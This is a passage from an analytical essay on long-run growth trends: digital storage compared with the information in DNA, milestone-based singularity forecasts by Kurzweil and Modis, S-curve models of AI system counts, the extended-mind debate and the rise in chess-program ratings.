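IDC, a market research firm whose earlier estimates were among Makarenko's sources, later estimated that the world created or copied 64 zettabytes of data in 2020. Makarenko's S-curve gave about 12 for that year, while the exponential he rejected also gives 64 when extended to 2020. The close match is partly luck, since IDC's figure is a rough estimate and the pandemic had moved much of life online that year. But the S-curve was too low by a factor of about five. Its data stopped at 19% of its supposed ceiling, which is too early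 to locate a ceiling, as Sandberg and colleagues showed.

Data production differs from data storage because people keep very little of the data they create. IDC put the world's installed storage capacity in 2020 at 6.7 zettabytes. Growth of 30–38% a year from 5 zettabytes in 2014 would have produced 24 to 35 zettabytes by 2020. Growth of 25% a year from 309 exabytes in 2007 would have produced 5.6 zettabytes, which is close to IDC's figure. The comparison is approximate because IDC counts hardware without adjusting for compression. Even so, storage seems to have kept growing at about its earlier rate as smartphones and cloud computing spread. At that rate, stored digital information would match the information in the biosphere's DNA in the second half of the 22nd century.

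### Copies of the same genome

The total for DNA counts every cell separately. An adult has about 60 trillion cells, and nearly all of them contain the same genome of 3 billion base pairs, which would fit into 750 megabytes. Hilbert and López put all the DNA in one adult's cells at around 10²² bytes. That is twice the figure Gillings and colleagues use for the world's digital storage in 2014, although they also write that digital storage vastly exceeds the DNA of a human adult.

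The comparison counts repeated information differently in the digital and DNA totals. Hilbert and López adjusted for compression, so a repeated film frame adds nothing to their total, but every identical cell adds its full genome to the total for DNA.

The estimate of the biosphere's information is far smaller if each species' genome is counted once instead of once per copy. This holds even if every genome is assumed to be as large as the largest known animal genome, which takes about 32 gigabytes. Ten million species would then need 0.3 exabytes, less than the world could store in 1986. A trillion species would need only about six times the 2014 total for digital storage.

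That bound leaves out differences between members of a species, which could be substantial among microbes because there are so many of them. Earth has about 1.2 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells. If each contributed just one bit found nowhere else, they would add 1.5 × 10²⁹ bytes. That is far more than the world's digital storage, but about 90 million times less than the total that Gillings and colleagues use.

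The date when digital information matches the biosphere's depends mainly on what counts as information in living things. Counting one genome per species, it happened before 1986, and counting one for every person alive, it happened in the early 1990s. Counting every copy in every cell, it is more than a century away. Excluding copies and empty space would lower the digital total too. Hilbert and López could not exclude empty space because they had no statistics on how full the world's disks were. Nobody has made the comparison with copies removed from both sides.

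A disk of random digits would score as high as a disk of genomes even in a count of distinct bits, though only the genomes could help anyone build an organism.

### Energy and materials

Gillings and colleagues also discuss whether there is enough energy for such growth. The relevant physical limit is Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one, and the lost information has to leave the device as heat. The minimum amount is

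E = kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. In principle, recording or processing information need not cost any energy as long as nothing erases it.

At that limit, energy would hardly restrict the forecast growth. A store holding as much information as all the DNA on Earth would have 1.1 × 10³⁸ bits, and erasing them all once would take 3 × 10¹⁷ joules. The AI chips sold by January 2026, drawing a total of 10 gigawatts, would use about that much energy in a year.

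*Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (Lingam, Frank and Balbi, 2023) cites a figure from earlier work that cells compute about a million times more efficiently than electronic devices. Cells can't use less energy than Landauer's limit, so by that figure electronics must use at least a million times the minimum. Erasing the whole store once would then take at least 3 × 10²³ joules, roughly 500 times as much energy as people now use in a year. Keeping the data would take much less, because a disk on a shelf needs no power, while a living cell constantly uses energy to maintain its DNA.

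With current technology, materials would run out sooner. A 30-terabyte hard disk weighs about 700 grams, so enough disks to hold as much information as Earth's DNA would weigh about four times as much as the Moon. Far denser storage is physically possible. Scientific American's *How Much Information Can Earth Hold?* applies a formula by the physicist Seth Lloyd to the whole planet and arrives at a maximum of 10⁵⁶ bits. The forecast is therefore consistent with the known laws of physics, but storage would have to become many orders of magnitude smaller and more efficient. Gillings and colleagues likewise expect continued growth to require either a larger energy supply or a major technical innovation.

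### Messages between cells and between machines

Lingam and colleagues made a separate comparison, of information in transit. They wanted to know how many bits per second living things send one another and when human technology might send more. For the living side they counted only bacteria and other cells without a nucleus, which greatly outnumber all other cells. Their estimate multiplies four numbers:

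- 7 × 10²⁹ cells living in biofilms, the dense layers that microbes form on surfaces
- 6 neighbours with which each cell can exchange chemical signals
- 0.004, the fraction of cells signalling at any moment, on the assumption that 40% are active and signal 1% of the time
- 0.0001 bits per second between each pair

The product is 1.7 × 10²⁴ bits per second. By the same method, human conversation comes to about 3 × 10¹¹ bits per second, assuming that 8 billion people each spend a tenth of their time talking within groups of about ten, at 39 bits per second. Internet traffic in 2017 was 3.8 × 10¹⁴ bits per second, more than 1,000 times as much as conversation, though most of the difference is due to the number of bits that sound and video take up. Internet traffic also now includes communication between machines, which probably accounted for about half of all internet connections by 2022 or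 2023.

Lingam and colleagues assumed that traffic would keep growing by 26% a year, the rate that the network company Cisco projected for 2017 to 2022. At that rate, technology, which was about nine orders of magnitude behind living things in 2022, would overtake them around 2113. They call sustained exponential growth a key assumption that may prove unrealistic.

The biological numbers are very uncertain, but the forecast date is not especially sensitive to them. Laboratory measurements of signalling in the gut bacterium *E. coli* range from 0.0001 to 0.01 bits per second. Using the highest value raises the biological total a hundredfold but delays the forecast date by only 20 years. Slower growth in traffic would delay it much more, to about 2139 at 20% a year and about 2250 at 10%.

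Lingam and colleagues find it intriguing that their date for transmission is so close to the one for storage. The agreement doesn't confirm either forecast, because the two measure different things and assume different growth rates. Transmission has to double 32 times and storage 51 times, and the dates nearly coincide only because the storage forecast assumes growth of 38% a year. At 26%, storage would match DNA around 2168.

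The biological total also depends on which activity one counts. Lingam and colleagues cite an optimistic estimate of 10³⁹ bits per second for the computing speed of all life, based on how fast cells transcribe their DNA into RNA. That is 15 orders of magnitude higher than their own figure for signals between cells. A technology growing by 26% a year would need about 150 years to grow by that factor.

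## Historical milestones as a measure of complexity: Kurzweil against Modis

Statistics on computing go back less than two centuries, and statistics on books go back about fourteen centuries. Some writers look for a longer trend in the dates of major events, such as the first cells, the first stone tools and the printing press. They argue that if these events come at ever shorter intervals, change was accelerating long before anyone built a computer. Kurzweil concludes from such a series that a technological singularity is near. The physicist Theodore Modis uses nearly the same events to argue that change is about to slow down.

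### One series from the first cells to the web

The idea that progress accelerates is older than the electronic computer. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on how quickly coal extraction was doubling. He expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

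Kurzweil calls his version the law of accelerating returns. In his 2001 essay, he argues that evolution speeds up because each stage supplies the methods for the next. DNA, for example, gave living things a way to record which designs had worked. Once a species had the ability to reason and a thumb to make things with, technology continued the process. A single method, such as shrinking transistors, grows exponentially until it reaches its limit, and then a new method replaces it. More effective processes also attract more money, which is why Kurzweil proposed double exponential growth for computing.

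On this account, the computer continues an old trend that leads to a technological singularity in the 2040s. Kurzweil (2005) writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that growth rates will stay finite, with no mathematical break, but that change will become too fast for unaided human brains to follow. He expects people to keep up by merging with their technology, which would make it an extension of them. But he also expects non-biological intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by 2100, and it is unclear what biological intelligence would then contribute.

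Kurzweil estimates that the rate at which fundamentally new methods appear doubles every decade. By his count, the twentieth century achieved about 20 years of progress at the pace of 2000, and the twenty-first will achieve about 20,000 years. Doubling every decade gives 14 years and 14,800 years, which are lower than his figures but of the same order of magnitude.

Kurzweil's main evidence for such a long trend is a set of milestone charts. For each event, they plot the time until the next event against how long ago it happened, both on logarithmic scales. In his own list, the intervals shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, as do those from fifteen other lists, whose sources include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl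 Sagan.

The acceleration may have begun later than in Kurzweil's account, which starts with the formation of atoms. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that the development of the universe slowed for a few billion years after the Big Bang.

### Why the line points to the present

A straight line on this kind of chart can mean that the wait for the next event is always the same fraction of the time left until the present. This roughly holds for a list of 28 milestones that Modis compiled and Kurzweil reproduced. On average, each milestone is a little less than half as far from the year 2000 as the one before. For example, writing and the wheel date from about 4,900 years before 2000, and Greek democracy from about 2,400. If the pattern had continued exactly, infinitely many milestones would have occurred before 2000. The chart therefore has a finite-time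 singularity at whatever date its maker takes as the present.

Measuring from another date gives a similar picture. The milestones from the first cities to the Industrial Revolution came 10,800, 4,707, 2,237, 1,240, 339 and 23 years before 1800, so they crowd towards 1800 instead.

Real acceleration would produce this crowding, but so would a tendency to remember recent events in more detail. Modis himself raised the second possibility in a 2012 book chapter, over the editor's vehement objections, and wrote that it alone could explain the exponential pattern. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was.

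Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that people are unlikely to forget the most important events. He adds that his forecasts depend mostly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onward, and that nobody would have forgotten a major event in so short a period. This answers the worry about memory fairly, but it means that the forecasts are based mostly on only six milestones.

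The lists also overlap. Two of the fifteen that Kurzweil combined are Modis's own compilations, and Modis had drawn on lists by Sagan and the biochemist Paul Boyer that Kurzweil's chart also includes separately. Some of the agreement between lists therefore comes from counting the same list twice. Even authors who worked separately had probably learned much the same history.

Counts of books produced and measurements of calculating speed show that some of the acceleration is real, but the milestone charts add little to this evidence.

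### Complexity from the time between milestones

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, tried to turn such events into a measurement. He combined thirteen lists and grouped events with similar dates into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He assumed that a milestone is more important if it adds more complexity, and also if the world then stays unchanged for longer. Importance is therefore added complexity multiplied by the time until the next milestone, which gives

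added complexity = importance ÷ years until the next milestone

Modis also assumed that all 28 milestones are equally important. He could then set importance to 1, so the complexity each milestone adds is 1 divided by the wait.

| Milestone | Average date | Years to the next | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1461 | 316 | 0.003 |
| Industrial Revolution, political revolutions | 1777 | 123 | 0.008 |
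| Modern physics, electricity, cars, aircraft | 1900 | 50 | 0.020 |
| Nuclear energy, structure of DNA, transistor | 1950 | 45 | 0.022 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | Not yet known in 2002 | |

The calculation uses only an event's date and the date of the next one, so later events can change the calculated complexity of earlier ones. Modis at first expected the next milestone in 2033, which would have given the internet a value of 0.026. When he later decided that the next milestone had been AI, in 2023, the internet's value rose to 0.036.

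Modis fitted an S-curve to the running total of complexity:

total = M ÷ (1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))

Here x is the number of the milestone rather than its date, M is the ceiling, α sets the steepness and x₀ is the midpoint. The amount added per milestone follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at x₀. The midpoint fell almost exactly on the latest milestone. Modis put the total at 50.1% of its ceiling in 1990, though his table dates that milestone to 1995.

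He also fitted an exponential, in which each milestone adds about 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the same data could be the first half of an S-curve or a sequence leading to a singularity. The two fits differ noticeably only at the last data point. The exponential puts the milestone after 1950 at about 1979, but Modis's came in 1995.

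The S-curve's advantage thus depends largely on one date, and choosing that date was a matter of judgement. Kurzweil's list includes the personal computer, which came fourteen years before the World Wide Web, and counting it as a milestone would have brought the data close to the exponential. Most of the lists Modis combined ended before the twentieth century, so only a few covered the dates that mattered most. Modis chose the S-curve based on "the quality of the fits and common sense".

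### Five milestones by 2021

Although the curves fit the past about equally well, their forecasts differ enormously.

| Milestone | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

On the exponential, each gap between milestones is less than half the previous one, so infinitely many milestones would arrive before the end of 2021. The gaps lengthen on the S-curve. Modis's curve is exponential only when plotted against milestone number, and it has a finite-time singularity when plotted against calendar time.

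Kurzweil's own rule gives similar dates, so the test is relevant to his views even though he did not forecast a singularity in 2021. If milestones become twice as frequent every decade, and one interval lasted from 1950 to 1995, the next five milestones should have come in about 2005, 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2020.

Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, reports that none of the five milestones appeared. He saw many smaller advances, but nothing as important as the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. This counts heavily against the exponential, since even a generous observer would struggle to name five developments between 1995 and 2021 that each mattered as much as nuclear energy.

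The claim that there were no milestones at all is weaker. Modis treats modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane as a single milestone around 1900. By the same rule, smartphones, social networks and cloud computing might together count as one around 2009, the first date for which the exponential trend predicts a new milestone.

The failure of one very steep curve does not show that change is slowing down either. Milestones could keep arriving at a constant rate, or a little faster each time, and Modis tested neither possibility. In support of his view, he also cites a 2011 article by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas, *How many singularities are near and how will they disrupt human history?* They studied profound social changes over shorter periods, some of them driven by technology. Shorter periods are better to study because the records are fuller and there is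 less need to compare events as different as the origin of life and the internet.

### AI as the next milestone

Modis now counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and dates it to 2023. He had suggested a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields as a candidate for the milestone expected in 2033, so he regards the forecast as right about the event and ten years late. The wait after 1995 was 28 years, closer to the 38 years on the S-curve than to the 14 on the exponential. But the last three waits were 50, 45 and 28 years, so on Modis's own measure the newest milestone shows change speeding up.

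Modis then fitted a new S-curve to 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. The earlier curve had its midpoint at the internet milestone, while the new one has it about three-quarters of the way from the internet to AI, or around 2016. The new curve puts the milestone after AI between 2050 and 2052 instead of in 2078. He considers the two results largely compatible, but the midpoint moved later as new data arrived, which is the bias Sandberg and colleagues found in S-curves fitted too early.

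Fisher and Severini give another example. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population, though he presented the figure as notional. In the United States it has since reached about 92%. Internet use at least has an obvious upper limit of 100%, whereas nobody knows of such a limit for the complexity of civilisation. Kurzweil has replied that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off, which nobody can determine from early data.

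Nobody agreed in advance on who would decide whether AI counts. Modis wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates for the new study, but his four main sources were:

- Sagan's list
- Boyer's list
- a list he had made with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz
- 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited

Four other scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, looked at Modis's list and each suggested one or two additions. Sagan and Boyer had made their lists more than twenty years before 2023, so the judgement about AI came mainly from Modis, ChatGPT and a few people who had already seen Modis's list.

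It may still be correct, and AI's results in 2026 make it easier to defend. The date of AI's arrival is less certain. If AI arrived in 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, the gap since the previous milestone was only 17 years, close to the 14 years forecast by the exponential.

The forecast also left open what the events would be. Boyer had ended his list with two undated future milestones. In the first, human activities devastate other species and the environment, and in the second, humans disappear. Modis remarked that some scientists might consider these a better match for 2033 and 2078 than a technological singularity. Because either AI or an environmental disaster could fulfil the forecast, we can learn very little from it about what to expect.

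### Complexity and entropy

Modis also has a theoretical reason to expect a decline. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and in a closed system it tends to rise to a maximum. Modis defines it as information content, since describing a messy room takes more information than describing a tidy one. He defines complexity as a system's capacity to take in information at a given time, or informally as how hard the system is to describe.

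He illustrates the difference with a cup of coffee and cream. Before anyone stirs it, the cup is easy to describe because the cream is on top. It is easy to describe again once the two are fully mixed. In between, it is full of swirls and much harder to describe. Entropy rises throughout, but complexity rises and then falls. The physicist Sean Carroll and two colleagues, Scott Aaronson and Lauren Ouellette, found this pattern in calculations for such a cup. Modis generalises it by defining complexity C as the rate at which entropy S changes:

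C = dS/dt

If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity must follow a bell-shaped curve and decline after the midpoint.

Under this definition, a system at equilibrium would have zero complexity whatever its structure, because its entropy has stopped changing. Modis accepts that this would be wrong and says that, in general, the relationship holds only qualitatively.

The coffee cup is also a poor model of civilisation, because nothing enters the cup once the cream is in, whereas the Earth constantly receives sunlight and gives off heat. Modis acknowledges that his milestones describe such an open system. Even if physics requires the complexity of the whole universe to decline eventually, human complexity need not peak around now.

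A more serious problem is that Modis changed what his numbers measure. In 2002 he calculated how much complexity each milestone *adds* and concluded that the growth of complexity had reached its maximum rate, which means that complexity will keep increasing, but more slowly. In the later papers he treats the same amounts as complexity itself and their running total as entropy, so he predicts that complexity is about to fall. But a teenager who grows eight centimetres one year and three the next is still getting taller. The milestones are evidence for a slowdown at most, and the predicted decline results only from the change in definition.

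### Genomes and energy

Other researchers have measured complexity without choosing milestones. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) use the length of functional, non-repeating DNA in a genome. They plotted this length for major groups of organisms against when each group appeared. On a logarithmic chart, the points lie close to a straight line, with a doubling time of 376 million years.

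This conflicts with the milestone charts. Between the origin of life and the first apes, the intervals between Modis's milestones shrink more than a hundredfold, while genomes grow at a roughly constant rate on this measure. Sharov and Gordon do see signs of modest acceleration, since the largest bacterial genomes took about twice as long to double as those of organisms whose cells have a nucleus.

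Sharov and Gordon also extend the line back to a single pair of DNA letters, which gives a date 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. They conclude that life began elsewhere and later reached the Earth. The result could equally mean that the earliest genomes grew faster than later ones. They reject this, arguing that early life lacked efficient ways to copy itself and so probably evolved more slowly.

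They put the doubling time of functional complexity for humans today at about 20 years. They attribute the acceleration to new ways of processing information outside the genome, including brains, language, books, computers and the internet. On this view, computers joined an acceleration that was already under way. The world's stored information has doubled several times as often, so presumably much of it added no new function.

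In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, Chaisson (2014) measures complexity by energy flow instead. He divides the power flowing through a system by its mass and finds that this figure has generally risen from galaxies and stars to animals and human societies. The table converts some of his figures to watts per kilogram.

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer society | 4 |
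| World society today | 50 |
| ENIAC, 1940s | 6 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer, 1970s | 32 |
| Desktop computer, 1990 | 20 |
| MacBook laptop | 28 |
| Commercial airliner | about 1,000 |
| Military jet | about 10,000 |

By this measure a military jet is more than 300 times as complex as a laptop. Chaisson suggests that machines that fly in three dimensions may really be more complex, and he stresses that he isn't measuring intelligence.

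The measure barely reflects progress in computing. The figure for the laptop is between four and five times ENIAC's, whereas Nordhaus's index of computing power rose about 500 million-fold between typical machines of the 1940s and those of 2000–2006. The figure fell between the Cray-1 and the 1990 desktop computer, while the number of transistors on a chip grew enormously. This fits poorly with Chaisson's suggestion that the rise in energy flow may be the underlying reason for Moore's law. A chip that does the same work on less power scores lower, although such efficiency gains helped make laptops possible.

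Chaisson compares a technological singularity to earlier transitions, such as the origins of life and language, and does not regard it as unique. He thinks the long rise in complexity is probably the sum of many S-curves.

### Three waves of AI systems

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, apply the idea of adding up S-curves to AI. They used yearly figures from Our World in Data for the total number of notable AI systems that researchers had built between 1950 and 2023. Their model adds one S-curve for each wave of AI:

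L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ ÷ (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

For each wave, aᵢ is the number of systems it eventually adds, mᵢ is the date of fastest growth, and a larger wᵢ makes the wave last longer.

| Wave | Systems added | Fastest growth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 |
| Third (deep learning) | 1,665 | 2024 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the third wave will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough, and that a technological singularity is therefore unlikely in the foreseeable future. Their model's average error was 3%, compared with 35% for a single exponential, but a curve with ten adjustable numbers ought to fit better than a much simpler one.

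They also tested the log-periodic power law, a formula best known from studies of stock-market bubbles, in which growth accelerates in ever quicker waves towards a critical date. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, it scored 168.9 and the sum of S-curves scored 168.6. The difference is negligible, so the total number of systems is not enough to determine whether growth will level off or is heading towards a critical date. The S-curves scored clearly better on systems from universities alone.

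The date of fastest growth, 2024, is again suspiciously close to the end of the data. To check it, Jin and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the number of AI papers posted online up to 2023, and its midpoint also fell in 2024. They treat the agreement as confirmation, but the same bias toward the end of the data would affect both fits.

A count of systems doesn't measure what the systems can do. A program that plays draughts and a model that writes software each add one to the total, so AI could keep improving quickly even if researchers released fewer notable systems each year.

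The model also has more in common with Kurzweil's theory than its conclusion suggests. Kurzweil, too, expects each technology to level off and another to take over. In this data, the second wave was about four times as large as the first, and the third about 26 times as large as the second. Jin and colleagues expect new breakthroughs before the third wave ends, but their forecast of a levelling-off leaves out a fourth wave. The counts up to 2023 cannot show when one will begin or how large it will be.

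## Extending the mind or replacing it: the argument and the record of chess

The number of AI systems doesn't show whether they extend human work or replace it. Several writers have argued that computers extend thought much as pencils and books did, and so continue a long history of people working with tools. Chess can be used to test that argument because people and programs are rated on the same scale, and records of programs go back to 1957.

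### Mazlish's fourth discontinuity

The historian Bruce Mazlish made the broadest case for continuity in 1967. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, summarises his argument that three thinkers had each closed a supposed gap that flattered people. Copernicus closed the gap between the Earth and the rest of the universe, Darwin the one between people and animals, and Freud the one between the conscious mind and the unconscious. Mazlish called these gaps discontinuities, meaning differences in kind, not the sudden jumps in a trend that AI Impacts looked for. He expected a fourth, between people and machines, to close too. Byrne, in *Technology and Human Existence*, quotes his conclusion: "We cannot think any longer of man without a machine."

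In *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993), Mazlish claimed that people and machines have shaped each other's development and that they differ only in degree. The first claim is clearly true, and some anthropologists even think that making tools helped to produce the modern human body. The evidence for the second is much weaker. The book's reviewer in Kirkus Reviews accepted the shared history but thought the shared nature would remain a metaphor.

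Even if Mazlish was right on both points, it would not follow that machines extend people. Darwin showed that species are related, but related species still drive one another out. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993), Mazlish himself thought that computerised robots might become a new species, and that increasingly mechanical humans might become another, which would replace pre-computer humans.

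Byrne, writing during Jimmy Carter's presidency (1977–1981), objected that talk of "man" and "machine" hides who controls what. He felt in control of his hammer, though he could hardly have made one without the steel industry. An industrialist might see a whole network of factories as an extension of his own powers, but most people have no such control. On this view, the same machine can extend one person's powers and replace another person. ENIAC, for example, extended what the Army's scientists could calculate and took over the arithmetic of the women who had worked with desk calculators.

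### Symbiosis and augmentation

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept track of his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He looked for information, plotted graphs and converted other people's measurements into comparable units. He once spent several hours on calculations to compare six experiments, then saw the answer in a few seconds.

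*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed giving this clerical work to computers. Even if a machine had done the 85% instantly, the other 15% would have taken as long as before, so Licklider could have worked at most 6.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.15). That is one reason why a hundredfold increase in calculation could bring universities only modestly more research. Licklider kept records only on himself and hoped he wasn't typical. He also noticed that he had been choosing problems by how much clerical work they needed, so a computer could change which problems he chose as well as save him time.

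Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. A fig tree depends on a particular wasp to pollinate it, and the wasp's larvae depend on the fig for food. In the partnership he imagined, people would set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, while computers tested the hypotheses against data and did the routine work. The computers of 1960 calculated quickly but responded too slowly for this. He gave the example of a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week gets five minutes of preparation and 47 seconds of computing, by which time the battle is over.

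Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He also saw that machines were already replacing people. In some large control systems, the remaining operators were there "more to help than to be helped", mainly doing work that engineers had been unable to automate.

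In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, made the case for continuity more directly. He described his planned computer aids as extensions of the means people had always used to strengthen their abilities. He sorted those means into artifacts, language, methods and training, and argued that researchers should study the whole system of a trained person using them. Someone may plan a short memo entirely in their head but a long one on paper. In the second case, the ability to plan belongs to the person and the paper together.

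A change in one small ability can spread through such a system. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy any passage from an old draft into a new one. Writers could put down their thoughts in any order and rearrange them later, which would let them handle more complicated arguments, keep more elaborate files and change how they approached other tasks. Word processors later made such copying ordinary.

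Engelbart saw continuity in what tools do but a possible break in how fast they improve. New office equipment had reached the market slowly and changed procedures gradually, and he expected deliberate research on the whole system to speed this up considerably. In 2019, Gaines reviewed five decades of work on interactive computing in *From facilitating interactivity to managing hyperconnectivity*. He concluded that the early visions had largely come true, but thought the pioneers had paid too little attention to malicious users. Licklider's forecast that symbiosis might be a temporary stage was still untested in most kinds of work.

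### Otto's notebook

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further and argued that some tools are literally part of the mind. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) retells their main example. Inga wants to visit a gallery, remembers where it is and goes there. Otto has trouble remembering things, so he writes important information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the gallery's address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook should count as part of Otto's memory because it does for him what biological memory does for Inga.

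They held that only some useful objects qualify. Otto's notebook does because he can reach it whenever he needs it, consults it easily, and trusts its contents without checking, as Inga trusts her memory. An encyclopaedia in a distant library would meet none of these conditions.

Critics such as Fred Adams, Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Rupert reply that the argument confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. A pianist depends on the piano throughout a performance, but the piano does not become part of her musical memory. Otto's notebook might likewise cause him to believe something without containing any of his beliefs.

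Some later defenders gave up the idea that a tool must work like a piece of the brain. They argued that the tool can do something the brain does badly, as long as the thinking emerges from the two together and would be different without the tool. This account fits a mathematician's diagram better than the comparison with memory does, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, since the pianist could not perform without the piano either.

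*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) avoids the dispute over where the mind ends. It argues that even if an AI system only supports a user's thinking from outside, removing or changing the system disrupts that thinking, and whoever does so needs a good reason. This argument works for the ethical question, but it also implies that a tool's practical importance doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved.

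*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) aims to settle the boundary by experiment. It proposes that an AI system becomes part of a user's thinking when the two adapt to each other, the system does the same job as the mental function it stands in for, and each affects what the other does. According to the paper, anyone who disagrees must either reject functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the job it does, or name something the system still lacks. There seems to be a third option, because what a state does is a separate question from whose state it is. A couple who have shared a diary and finished each other's sentences for forty years may meet all three conditions, yet a functionalist can still count them as two minds.

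Whether computers replace people depends less on whether a tool counts as part of the mind than on whether it needs a person to work. Otto's notebook is useless without a reader. A program that can finish the job by itself might be closely tied to its user's thinking and still do the job no better with the user's help.

### Systems that choose their own steps

A notebook contains only what someone wrote in it, while a language model composes new text, responds to the user and may decide what to do next. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that working with a language model can therefore produce a "midtended" form of agency, closer to forming an intention than to using an instrument. For example, if a writer stops halfway through a sentence and likes the ending a program suggests, the suggestion has helped to form a thought the writer had not finished. *Generative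 midtended cognition* (2024) develops the idea with examples from drawing and writing, and considers the risk that users become less creative or feel alienated from the result.

In the argument, Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he trusts it automatically. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that a sensible user should not trust a language model automatically, because accepting its answers without checking is the most common way teams of people and AI fail. Someone who uses a model well is therefore consulting it rather than making it part of their mind, since the automatic trust this would require is a misuse of the model.

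*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers the term "AI extenders", which José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced in 2019. An extender increases what a person can do without requiring automatic trust. Unlike a notebook or calculator, it can adapt to its user and perform much of the task itself, so the user's skill may decline, or someone may use the extender to manipulate the user. The useful questions are therefore what the person and the system achieve together and how the person fares when they have to work without it.

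Clark replied to such worries in his 2025 article *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued that generative AI can in principle become part of an extended mind, and called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits of criticism that keep outside help from degrading a person's own thinking. In an interview that Downes quotes, Clark said he expected people to get used to extending their minds with personalised AI, provided the outside information is properly integrated with what the brain knows.

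Trusting outside memory was already risky before generative AI. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers memorised a list of words and could type it out as an aid. When the researchers slipped an extra word into the typed list, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there from the start. Clark also worries that power cuts or cyberattacks could suddenly remove services people rely on.

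His reply makes extension depend on how people use a system, which seems right, since one person can use the same program both to extend their thinking and to replace it. Someone who has AI convert a unit or find a reference still makes the intellectual judgements. *Doom Researching* contrasts this with asking AI which questions matter and what to conclude, which it counts as replacing the user's own reflection.

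The extended mind can also have something other than a person at its centre. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) discusses language models that look up documents in an outside store before answering, much as Otto looks up an address in his notebook. One example, Digital Andy, draws on philosophical writing without further training. If the notebook can be part of Otto's memory, the document store may be part of the machine's system on the same grounds. The notebook argument shows at most that thinking can spread over several parts, and it gives no reason to expect that one of them will always be a person.

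### Chess programs from 1957 to 2019

Alan Turing wrote a chess-playing algorithm around 1950, before any available computer could run it, so a person had to work through it by hand. The algorithm searched only two moves ahead, yet each move took 15 to 30 minutes to calculate. A modern computer would need less than five milliseconds. By 1957, Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 could play a full game, and in 1967 MacHack IV entered a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four against an amateur.

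Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings and computing power of 31 programs from 1957 to 2019. They used the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If one player is rated d points above another, that player's expected share of the points is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a draw counting as half a point. Equal players expect 50% each, and a player who is 400 points ahead expects 91%.

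Programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year, while the computing power they used grew by 38% a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power came with a gain of 242 points, close to the 200 that the designers of IBM's Deep Blue had assumed when planning it. At 38% a year, computing power grows tenfold in about seven years, which adds roughly 34 points a year, so it could account for about nine-tenths of the average gain.

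Chess needs so much computing power because the possible continuations multiply with every move. If each player always had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) would mean evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead, a million. Better software can ignore hopeless continuations or judge positions more accurately, but each additional move ahead still takes far more computation.

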